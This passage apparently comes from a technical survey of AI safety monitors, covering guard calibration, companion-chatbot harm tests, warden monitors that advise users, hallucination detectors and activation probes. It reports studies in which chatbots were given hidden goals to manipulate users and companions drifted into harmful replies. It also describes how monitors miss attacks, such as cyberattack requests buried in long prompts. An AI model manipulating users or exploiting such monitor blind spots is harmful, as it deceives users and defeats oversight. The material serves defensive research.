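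The general-purpose models were much better at recognising harmful instructions than at avoiding harm when they carried out the tasks themselves. GPT-5-mini recognised 82% of the harmful instructions as a judge but avoided the harm in only 44% of them as an agent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 73% and 33%. Telling the agents in their standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests lowered their rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 points. A separate check therefore has some value even when the monitor and the agent are the same model, because a model judges requests more strictly when it has no task to finish. In this test, having a general-purpose model only judge requests worked much better than using a smaller model trained for safety.

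### How far to trust a guard's confidence

Passing just the doubtful cases to a larger model works only if the guard is well calibrated, and ordinary guards often are not. Lek and colleagues showed prompts to several guards a few words at a time and found that the score often jumped to near certainty as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. In variants of one prompt, moving the words "credit card details" could reverse the verdict. They blame training that rewards the guard only for getting one word right, "safe" or "unsafe", because it can then succeed by learning shortcuts and ignoring most of the text.

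Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, asks how well each label would explain the message. It uses a masked-diffusion model, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The guard hides about 15% of the words in the message, tells the model that the message is unsafe and measures how well it predicts what is missing. It then does the same with the label "safe". The score compares the results:

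score = ln P(message | unsafe) − ln P(message | safe)

probability of unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the message is three times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", the score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the probability that the message is unsafe is 75%. This assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. If only 1 message in 100 is unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of about 3%, so an operator would have to adjust the figure before using it as the chance of harm in real traffic.

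Lek and colleagues measured calibration by grouping each guard's verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. This average, called the **expected calibration error**, was 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, or about 9 and 14 percentage points.

Despite its better calibration, LLaDA-Guard detected harm only slightly better than WildGuard, with an average F1 of 84.9 against 84.8. The two differed more on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of these, WildGuard 23% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%, though Llama Guard 3's average F1 was lower, at 78.1. LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation, because it fills in three random selections of hidden words under each label, while an ordinary guard predicts a single word.

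Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe messages above safe ones, but its F1 suffered because Lek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every guard. An operator with labelled examples from its own users could recover some of that loss by choosing a better threshold. Without such examples, it has to rely on the guard's confidence scores as they are.

Labelled examples are hard to get when a company has promised its customers that nobody will read their messages. The Microsoft study *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) therefore trained a second model to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. It used 13 public datasets and always tested the second model on one that model had not seen. On average, the guard model Granite Guardian detected 41% of unsafe inputs, gpt-oss-safeguard 51% and Qwen3Guard 54%. Many of the datasets consist of attacks, and deliberate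 evasion lowers detection.

GPT-5.4 did best when it was given ten worked examples before judging the guards' verdicts. It was right about 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the guard, while the guards themselves were right 58% to 69% of the time. Because there are only two possible verdicts, rejecting one means choosing the other. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a better guard, which is further evidence that large general-purpose models currently judge harm more accurately than small guards do.

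GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers, so Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models to estimate how likely each verdict was to be right. These estimates were badly calibrated, with an error of at least 0.206. They were more useful for ranking verdicts, so that an operator could accept the most trustworthy ones and send the rest to a larger model or a person. However, to keep errors among the accepted verdicts to 10%, the operator could accept only 24% to 36% of all verdicts, even with the best-performing second model for each guard. Having to check the rest removes much of the saving from using a small guard.

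### Harm that develops during a conversation

Chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner can hurt the user without producing anything that a standard policy forbids. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this role, using 1,300 generated settings, each with an invented user, a companion suited to that user and a situation that might provoke a particular harm. One language model played the user and pushed for the harmful behaviour, while the model under test played the companion without being told that it was a test.

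On average, the companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. In 84% of the harmful seven-exchange conversations, the companion's first reply was acceptable and the harmful behaviour came later. A safety test that stops after one reply would miss most of these failures. A companion with a low overall rate could also have a specific weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved harmfully in only 3.8% of conversations, but in 27% of those that tested for infidelity, a harm specific to relationships.

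Liao and colleagues used these failures to train a guard called CompanionGuard. For each harmful conversation, they cut the record just before the companion's first harmful reply to make a safe example, and just after it to make an unsafe one. The two versions differ by a single exchange, so the guard has to learn to detect that difference. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 such examples and kept 857 for testing.

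| Monitor | F1 for detecting harm | Macro-F1 for naming the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 77.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 51.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, with the companion policy | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the companion policy | 26.4 | 20.2 |

CompanionGuard, the specialised guard, is much better than the general-purpose judges at identifying the type of harm, but no better than the best of them at detecting harm. For a system that only blocks or passes replies, the main benefit of the small guard would be its lower cost. Identifying the type matters more if the system's response depends on it, for example if a sign of self-harm should bring up a crisis line. Even CompanionGuard had trouble with the subtler harms, with an F1 of 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard of the user, although no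 other monitor tested did better on either.

Giving a guard model a new policy does not always help. The companion policy raised gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 for detecting harm from 48.2 to 58.5 but lowered Llama Guard 3's from 35.4 to 26.4. Llama Guard 3 became useful for this task only after training on examples.

There are reasons to doubt how well CompanionGuard would work in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the labels, so the guard may have learned to judge conversations the way that model does. The same model is also one of the judges in the comparison. This is less worrying because Claude Sonnet 5 agreed closely with human labels when Liao and colleagues checked it. The safe examples are a bigger problem, because they all come from conversations in which the companion misbehaved one exchange later. The test therefore does not show how often the guard would interrupt an ordinary, harmless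 conversation.

On AICompanionBench, a set of real conversations with AI companions, CompanionGuard scored an F1 of 59.3 for detecting harm. That is about twice the 30.4 scored by the untuned Llama Guard 3, but well below CompanionGuard's score on invented conversations.

### Advising the user instead of blocking the chatbot

Blocking is a crude response to manipulation, because a manipulative message may look like ordinary advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that can warn users but cannot block messages. This "warden" is an ordinary general-purpose model that reads the conversation after each chatbot message and either stays silent or sends the user a note that the chatbot never sees. The note gives a risk level, explains the concern in two or three sentences and suggests a specific action. The user can ignore the note.

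The researchers recruited 120 people, who each made four decisions with help from a chatbot: choosing a job candidate, setting a coding assistant's access to their files, picking a business plan to present and investing in one of three funds. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high fee. About half of the participants had a warden. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

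The manipulative chatbot got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. The 19-point reduction for the hiring decision was too small for the study to rule out chance.

The notes also did some damage when the chatbot was honest, leaving people with a warden 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. Part of this drop was harmless, because users who refused to share a whole folder in the file-access task usually offered to send the specific files the assistant needed.

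Whether a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. In 100 manipulative conversations it would prevent 35 bad decisions, and in 100 honest ones it would cause about 9. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the two effects balance when about 20% of conversations are manipulative. Manipulation is probably rarer than that on most commercial chatbots, so a warden that is always on would do more harm than good there. It would be more useful where manipulation is common, or where being manipulated does far more harm than being too cautious, as when a stranger asks for access to someone's files.

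Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations covering 14 kinds of decision, with a language model in place of the user. The warden cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also cut the success rate of honest assistants by 14.8 percentage points. The warden's capability made little difference. In a comparison within model families, manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against a weak warden and 10.8% of the time against one as capable as themselves. This is encouraging for using a weaker model to monitor a more capable one, although the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did.

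The explanation in the note seems to matter. In the simulations, the manipulator's success was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it sent only a general warning. Telling the simulated user at the start to watch for manipulation also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better. Nobody has made either comparison with real people, so some of the protection in the human study may have come from participants knowing that a security adviser was present. The study also had no group in which the monitor blocked messages, so it does not show whether advice works better than blocking. Advice leaves the decision with the user, and the manipulator still succeeded in almost a third of the study's conversations.

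## Models that detect false statements

A statement can conflict with a supplied source, such as a patient's record, or it can be wrong about the world. Researchers call the first a **faithfulness error** and the second a **factual error**, and the two kinds of error require different monitors.

*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) gives an example of a faithfulness error. An extract from a staff handbook lists a shop's hours as 9 AM to 5 PM, Sunday to Saturday. The answer being checked gives the right hours but the wrong days, Monday to Friday. A small model can catch this error without any other information about the shop, because it only has to compare two sentences.

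A monitor looking for factual errors may have nothing to compare an answer against. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A monitor can't tell which is right unless it already has the fact or looks it up, and small models usually store fewer facts. With retrieval, a small model can check the answer against a page about sotorasib, but its verdict then depends on the page being accurate.

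A statement can also have one fault without the other, because a patient's record may, as noted earlier, be wrong or out of date.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

*MiniCheck* (2024) contains an example of claim-by-claim checking. In a transcript about airlines, a speaker named Lin says that some airlines will blame weather and labour problems, which they consider out of their control. Another speaker, Trippler, accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. A language model summarised the discussion in one sentence with four claims, writing that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control but that experts disagree.

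| Claim in the summary | Evidence in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines say weather is beyond their control | Lin reports this | Supported |
| Some airlines say labour problems are beyond their control | Lin reports this | Supported |
| Experts disagree about weather | Trippler accepts the excuse | Not supported |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | Trippler rejects the excuse | Supported |

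Three of the four claims (75%) are supported. A checker that only looked for shared words would probably pass all four, because the transcript does contain a disagreement.

The share of claims that are supported is a poor measure of how serious an error is. A discharge summary with 40 claims, one of which is an invented drug, scores 97.5%. A hospital would do better to hold back any summary with an unsupported claim, but false alarms then add up across claims, as they do across an agent's many tool calls. If its mistakes are independent, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims would pass a faultless summary of 40 claims only 45% of the time.

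Claim-by-claim checking also takes a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* cites a set of biographies that are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 claims each. Comparing every claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

It is unclear whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, it raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the best small checker's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Splitting worked better for Cheung, whose two small models read an answer one sentence at a time. The pair reached an F1 of 0.81 at telling correct answers from partly correct ones, 6.6% better than a single small model that read the whole answer. But some of that gain came from using two models, and the test had only about 100 sets of questions, with thresholds chosen to give the best scores.

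Splitting a text into separate claims shows which claim failed, even if this doesn't improve accuracy, so someone can correct that claim and leave the rest alone. It can also help a search engine find the right evidence for each claim.

### Detectors trained to compare

MiniCheck is a small model designed to do this comparison as well as GPT-4. There were few labelled examples of real errors to train it on, so GPT-4 wrote artificial ones. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document that included all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model can't tell the two documents apart by topic or vocabulary, so it has to learn to check every fact.

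The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters and learned from 35,000 examples. About 14,000 were artificial, and the rest came from an existing dataset about whether one text follows from another. Its developers measured **balanced accuracy**, which gives faulty and faultless cases equal weight however common each is:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + share of faultless cases passed)

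Across ten datasets, MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking the test's roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

MiniCheck gives a verdict without reasons. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters that also explains its verdict. They started with examples for which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written explanations. They discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict was wrong, if the explanation did not make the untrained model more confident of the right verdict, or if the example helped little with other kinds of case. They then used reinforcement learning to reward FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

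The filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000 and raised FaithLens's macro-F1 on 12 tasks from 81.2 to 86.4. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and a later version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters scored 80.7. Checking 1,200 samples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is so small that it is only weak evidence that FaithLens is better. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 tasks and FaithLens on four, with one tie, and FaithLens's higher average comes mostly from two summarisation tasks. Si and colleagues also used a cleaned version of the benchmarks, because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled. The result still shows that a small specialised model can match a much larger general-purpose one at comparing a claim with a source, for less than a hundredth of the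 price.

FaithLens's explanations need more testing. Si and colleagues rated them only where the verdict was correct, so nobody knows whether its explanations for wrong verdicts are just as convincing. A nurse who reads a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict might be worse off than one who reads no explanation.

### Asking the same question several times

Farquhar and colleagues' method looks for **confabulations** without checking answers against a source. They define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the same question can produce a different answer on another try. The monitor asks the model the same question several times (ten in their main tests), and another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question is about the capital of France.

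The **semantic entropy** measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, P(c) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full method calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. If the monitor can't obtain those probabilities, it can instead use the share of sampled answers in each group, which worked about as well.

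If six of ten answers about sotorasib give G12C, three give G12D and one gives G12V, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A developer can set a threshold above which the system declines to answer or searches for evidence.

But if all ten answers are G12D, the entropy is also 0, and the monitor passes a wrong answer with the lowest possible score. This happens when a model has learned a mistake from its training data or makes the same reasoning error every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors. More samples would not help, because they would probably give the same answer.

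Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over the exact wording scored 0.691, and a probe trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The method also depends on how strictly the software groups the answers. When some answers gave only the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, the software put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation.

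Results from smaller models are less encouraging. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) applied six detection methods to 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including semantic entropy, tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than false ones. The best method, in which the model evaluates its own answer, had an AUROC of only 0.688. The sample is small, but developers should at least check on labelled answers that a method's scores run in the expected direction.

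A monitor needs evidence from outside the model to catch errors the model makes consistently. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, trained small models to plan how to check each claim with tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. GPT-4o mini first tried many plans and wrote notes on its failures, which it used to make better plans. The small models then learned from its successful attempts. Once trained, one small model proposes a plan, and another predicts whether the plan will work and can have it revised before any search begins. Bao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks. The method requires several model calls and searches for each claim, which reduces the speed advantage of using small models.

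### Five decision models against GPT-6 Sol

Each detector above performs one fixed task. A decision model can perform a new task if the customer writes a question and the permitted answers. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. The five were jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx-decider from Perplexity, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which they ran through an interface that returns only decisions.

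The test had 9,852 items from six datasets, covering five types of hallucination. For each item, every judge received the same response, the same definition of the error, and the source if there was one, and had to decide whether the error was present. The scores below are balanced accuracy percentages.

| Type | What the judge has to find | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | A claim that conflicts with known facts | 78.9 (pplx-decider) | 81.6 |
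| Factual fabrication | An invented or unverifiable claim stated as fact | 82.7 (GPT-6 Luna) | 82.0 |
| Context inconsistency | A claim that the supplied source contradicts or does not support | 82.7 (pplx-decider) | 82.7 |
| Logical inconsistency | A contradiction within the response | 73.3 (pplx-decider) | 77.1 |
| Instruction inconsistency | A broken instruction | 71.1 (pplx-decider) | 78.9 |

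The whole test cost $0.21 with pplx-decider and $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol. Pplx-decider took an average of 0.3 seconds to respond, and GPT-6 Sol took 2.1 seconds. A developer who only needs to check answers against a source could therefore cut costs by more than 99% without losing balanced accuracy.

The judges had no source for the factual-error items, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Their good results on these items therefore do not show that a small model can detect factual errors without such knowledge. Only two of the five decision models have a published size, and both have 27 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the original MiniCheck.

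The factual scores also look better than they should. One of the two datasets contains real model answers in which people marked the errors, and the other contains errors planted by GPT-4o. On factual contradictions, GPT-6 Sol scored 67.3% on the real errors and 80.4% on the planted ones, but 81.6% on the two together. The combined score can exceed both because most of the faulty answers came from one dataset and most of the faultless ones from the other. A judge would therefore get a higher combined score if it flagged more answers in the dataset with most of the faulty ones. No judge scored above 67.3% on the real factual contradictions, so a company should expect worse results than the table suggests.

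Models with equal scores can also make very different errors. On context inconsistency, pplx-decider missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At these rates, if 10 of 100 hospital summaries were faulty, pplx-decider would correctly flag about 7 and raise about 3 false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol would correctly flag about 9 and raise about 26 false alarms. A hospital with few staff to review flags might prefer pplx-decider, but one that uses the monitor to catch dangerous drug errors might not.

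The errors that pplx-decider misses tend to be isolated or subtle. It caught 96% of responses with three or more unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one, compared with 91% for GPT-6 Sol. Its balanced accuracy also fell from 85% on responses written by Llama 2 models to 54%, close to guessing, on those by the stronger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and 80% on the same two groups. If this pattern holds for the newer models whose answers a company would be checking, the gap between the two judges is wider than the gap between their overall scores.

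Decision models did worst on tasks that required working through several steps or checking a list of constraints. The most accurate of them missed 41% of the responses that broke an instruction. GPT-6 Luna missed almost none, but it also flagged 89% of the responses that followed their instructions. Every judge struggled to find well-hidden contradictions. pplx-decider found 32% of the contradictions made by replacing a sentence in a document and GPT-6 Sol found 53%, but both found more than 90% of those made by inserting an extra sentence.

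All the judges were overconfident on average. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 16 percentage points above its accuracy. The gap was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna and 4 to 12 points for the other decision models. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. The comparison is not quite fair, because a decision model returns a probability for each label while GPT-6 Sol had to write down its own estimate. Still, the results give some reason to prefer a decision model when a judge's confidence is used to decide what to check again.

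### What a cascade saves and what it loses

A **cascade** is the arrangement suggested earlier for tool calls and guard models, in which a first model sends only its doubtful cases to another. Suppose a cheap check costs 1 unit and passes 5% of cases to one that costs 50. The average cost per case is

1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units

which is 7% of the cost of using the expensive check every time.

The cascade costs less than running the expensive check on every summary, but it misses more faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are faulty. The cheap check confidently flags 65 of these and confidently passes 20. The other 15 are among the 50 uncertain cases that go to the expensive check. Even if the expensive check makes no mistakes, the cascade finds at most 65 + 15 = 80 faulty summaries, because the 20 that the cheap check passed never reach it. If the expensive check would find 95 of the 100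 when run on every summary, the cascade cuts the cost by 93% but misses at least 15 more faulty summaries.

Passing on 20% of cases would raise the average cost to 11 units. This would catch missed faults only if the cheap check was less confident about them than about the cases it got right. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a decision model's confidence was higher for a random correct verdict than for a random wrong one only 67% to 73% of the time. Four of the five models made 10% to 30% of their mistakes with at least 90% confidence, so a cascade would rarely pass those mistakes on.

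Liu and colleagues did not test a cascade that ends with GPT-6 Sol. They cite earlier work in which jev passed uncertain cases to a general-purpose judge, and the pair matched that judge's accuracy at lower cost. They also cite a study using detailed marking criteria, in which the gains were limited because the two judges often made the same mistakes.

Their own cascade contains only decision models and starts with the most accurate one. That model passes the cases it is least confident about to the second-best model, which can pass some of them to the third. Although the later models are weaker, this raised balanced accuracy on three types of hallucination, to 82.2% on factual contradiction and 84.6% on both factual fabrication and context inconsistency. These scores are 1.9 to 3.3 points above the best single decision model's. The cascade cost 1% to 3% as much as GPT-6 Sol. A majority vote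 among the same three models was less accurate on every type, because two weaker models could outvote the best one even when it was confident and right.

These scores are slightly above GPT-6 Sol's on all three types, but Liu and colleagues had chosen the share of cases to pass on using the same test items. When they chose this share using four-fifths of the items and tested the cascade on the rest, it still beat its best member, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance. They had also chosen the models and their order using all the items, so even this check somewhat favours the cascade.

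The cascade did not help with logical inconsistency, where passing on any cases made the results worse. On instruction inconsistency, it gained 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, and stayed 7.1 points behind GPT-6 Sol. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping general-purpose judges for these two types. But GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of the contradictions in step-by-step reasoning, and some broken instructions can be detected without a language model. In one test item, the user asked for an answer with no spaces, which one line of ordinary code can check without error.

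## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model runs a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. A probe reads these numbers, called activations, which the model uses to choose its next token.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect examples of faulty and faultless text, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for faulty examples and low for faultless ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns this sum into a probability:

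p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. The expression w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and training produced weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. Activations of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would give 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3, which σ converts to a probability of 79%. Activations of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 would give −1.2, which converts to 23%.

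Reading a model's activations adds almost no computation at run time, because the model has to compute them anyway, whereas a guard model or an LLM judge has to process the whole conversation again. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) lists separate probes for a range of models with published weights. The probe for GLM-5.3 has 12 million parameters, which is far more than a linear probe needs but a tiny fraction of the model's 753 billion.

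A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, so using one in practice requires the model's weights or help from the company that holds them.

### Invented names in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web for each name or date in thousands of answers and marking the ones it could not support. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

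On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did better than a probe. The type of answer may explain some of the difference, because Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy to long answers. On short trivia questions, with a smaller Llama model, the two methods were almost level at 0.92 and 0.91.

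The probe worked well on subjects it was not trained on. It scored 0.87 on medical questions from a held-out dataset and 0.86 on mathematics problems, which contain no names to check. The length of the training answers affected scores more than the subject did. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many examples they were trained on, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

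At a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented details in long answers, and a version trained together with small additions to the model's layers caught 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

The probe was also not designed to find faithfulness errors, so it might give a low score to a real drug, such as nifedipine, that appears in the wrong patient's summary.

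### Inputs unlike the training data

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Operators can use these detections to decide where a check that uses more computing power is worthwhile, though a high-stakes conversation is not itself a fault. The researchers trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

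The probes' average AUROC on this unfamiliar material was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, assuming the monitored model was already running. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its AUROC. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although human reviewers largely agreed with the labels.

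*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a similar gap between AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold. Monitors that read activations reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the benchmark from McKenzie and colleagues. They detected 64% of cases when the threshold was set beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, and 74% when it was set to allow 10%.

Setting such a threshold also requires enough faultless examples. In a test with agents that use websites, Gao had only 23 independent ones. A monitor that wrongly flags 12% of faultless cases would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 23, so even a result with no false flags couldn't establish that the true rate is below 10%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold.

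Google DeepMind encountered a more severe failure when it developed probes for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so the researchers also tested the probes on harmful requests placed among large amounts of ordinary code.

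| How the monitor reaches its score | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with a weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
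| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt fails because a harmful sentence of 20 tokens makes up only 1/45,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this, but any of the hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens could then trigger a false alarm. A larger probe of this type flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging over short stretches of text is a compromise between the two, and it worked without long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

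Kramár and colleagues selected the ten-token probe for further tests. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several exchanges, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe's overall error score, which gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with wide margins of error. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since used these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini.

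### Detecting a failure or warning before it starts

A monitor that runs while a model writes can classify the finished response, detect a failure in progress or warn before a failure begins. Only a warning leaves time to act before any of the failure appears in the response. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests do not distinguish between these tasks, and proposes PREWARN, a method that does.

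PREWARN requires a set of responses in which someone has marked the token where each failure begins. The operator first chooses an error limit. In this study, the limit was the share of healthy responses in which the monitor may raise an alarm:

τ = the lowest threshold at which (healthy responses with an alarm) / (all healthy responses) ≤ β

If β is 5%, the monitor may raise an alarm in at most 50 of 1,000 healthy responses. A single flagged token counts as an alarm, so longer responses have more chances to trigger one. The researchers set the threshold on one group of responses and apply it unchanged to another. They compare when the first alarm occurs in each failing response with when the failure starts.

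De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on repetitive degeneration, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where the loops began, and people checked every response in the test sets that had reached the length limit. The researchers trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop. The main test sets contained 116 loops for Apertus, 284 for Llama and 315 for Mistral.

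They compared the probes with six rules that need no training. One flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. Three measure repetition in the text, and two measure the model's confidence in its own tokens, which rises during a loop. The table shows the length rule, one of the repetition rules and a linear probe, with β at 5%.

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarms that came before the loop | Median first alarm |
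|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the start |
| Apertus | Repetition rule | 0.982 | 30% | 148 after |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.999 | 66% | 172 before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 2,958 after |
| Llama | Repetition rule | 0.995 | 36% | 231 after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.999 | 59% | 137 before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 1.000 | 0% | 3,688 after |
| Mistral | Repetition rule | 0.998 | 20% | 192 after |
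| Mistral | Probe | 0.992 | 26% | 108 after |

The length rule has an almost perfect AUROC because every loop in this test runs to the length limit and few healthy responses do. It is useless as a warning, though, because it detects a loop only after the model has written all of it.

AUROC over whole responses hides this because it uses only the highest score in a response, wherever that score occurs. For a probe, the highest score usually comes deep inside the loop. When De Negri and colleagues kept only that score, almost all the early warnings disappeared and the AUROC stayed the same. They also ranked 27 probes by AUROC and by how much of the 256 tokens before a loop each one flagged. The two rankings correlated only weakly (0.33, where 1 means the same order), so an operator who chose a probe by its AUROC could easily pick one that gives less warning.

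Alarms raised at random would come before the loop 25% of the time for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. None of the six rules did much better than this. The probes did clearly better for Apertus and Llama, but for Mistral they were mostly useful for detecting loops that had already started.

The early warnings were also less reliable on new material. On prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1%, and the Llama and Mistral probes still detected almost every loop. But only 20% of the Llama probe's first alarms and 12% of the Mistral probe's came before the loop.

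De Negri and colleagues also trained probes together with small additions to the model's layers. For Apertus, this raised the share of flagged tokens just before the loop from 19% to 52%, but the share of first alarms that came in time rose only from 66% to 70%. Using these probes requires running part of the model a second time, which removes some of their computational advantage.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because a loop's first cycle contains no repetition for a text rule to measure. All six text rules are fixed formulas, so the results don't show whether a trained monitor that reads only text could warn as early. Loops are also an unusually clear failure. PREWARN could be hard to apply to a manipulative conversation, which may have no single token where the manipulation begins.

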